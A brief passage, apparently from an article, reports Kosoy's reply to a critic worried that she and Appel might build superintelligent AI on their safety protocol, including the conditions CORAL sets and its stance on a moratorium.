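One critic worried that Kosoy and Appel might decide for themselves that they had solved the problem and build a superintelligent AI on the protocol. Kosoy answered that she hopes someone will build one this way, but only after much more theoretical work and after tests on scaled-down models. She would also wait for stronger evidence unless other developers were about to build an unsafe system and refused to pause. She said CORAL would support a worldwide moratorium that applied to its own work, but without one it wouldn't promise to wait until academics agreed.
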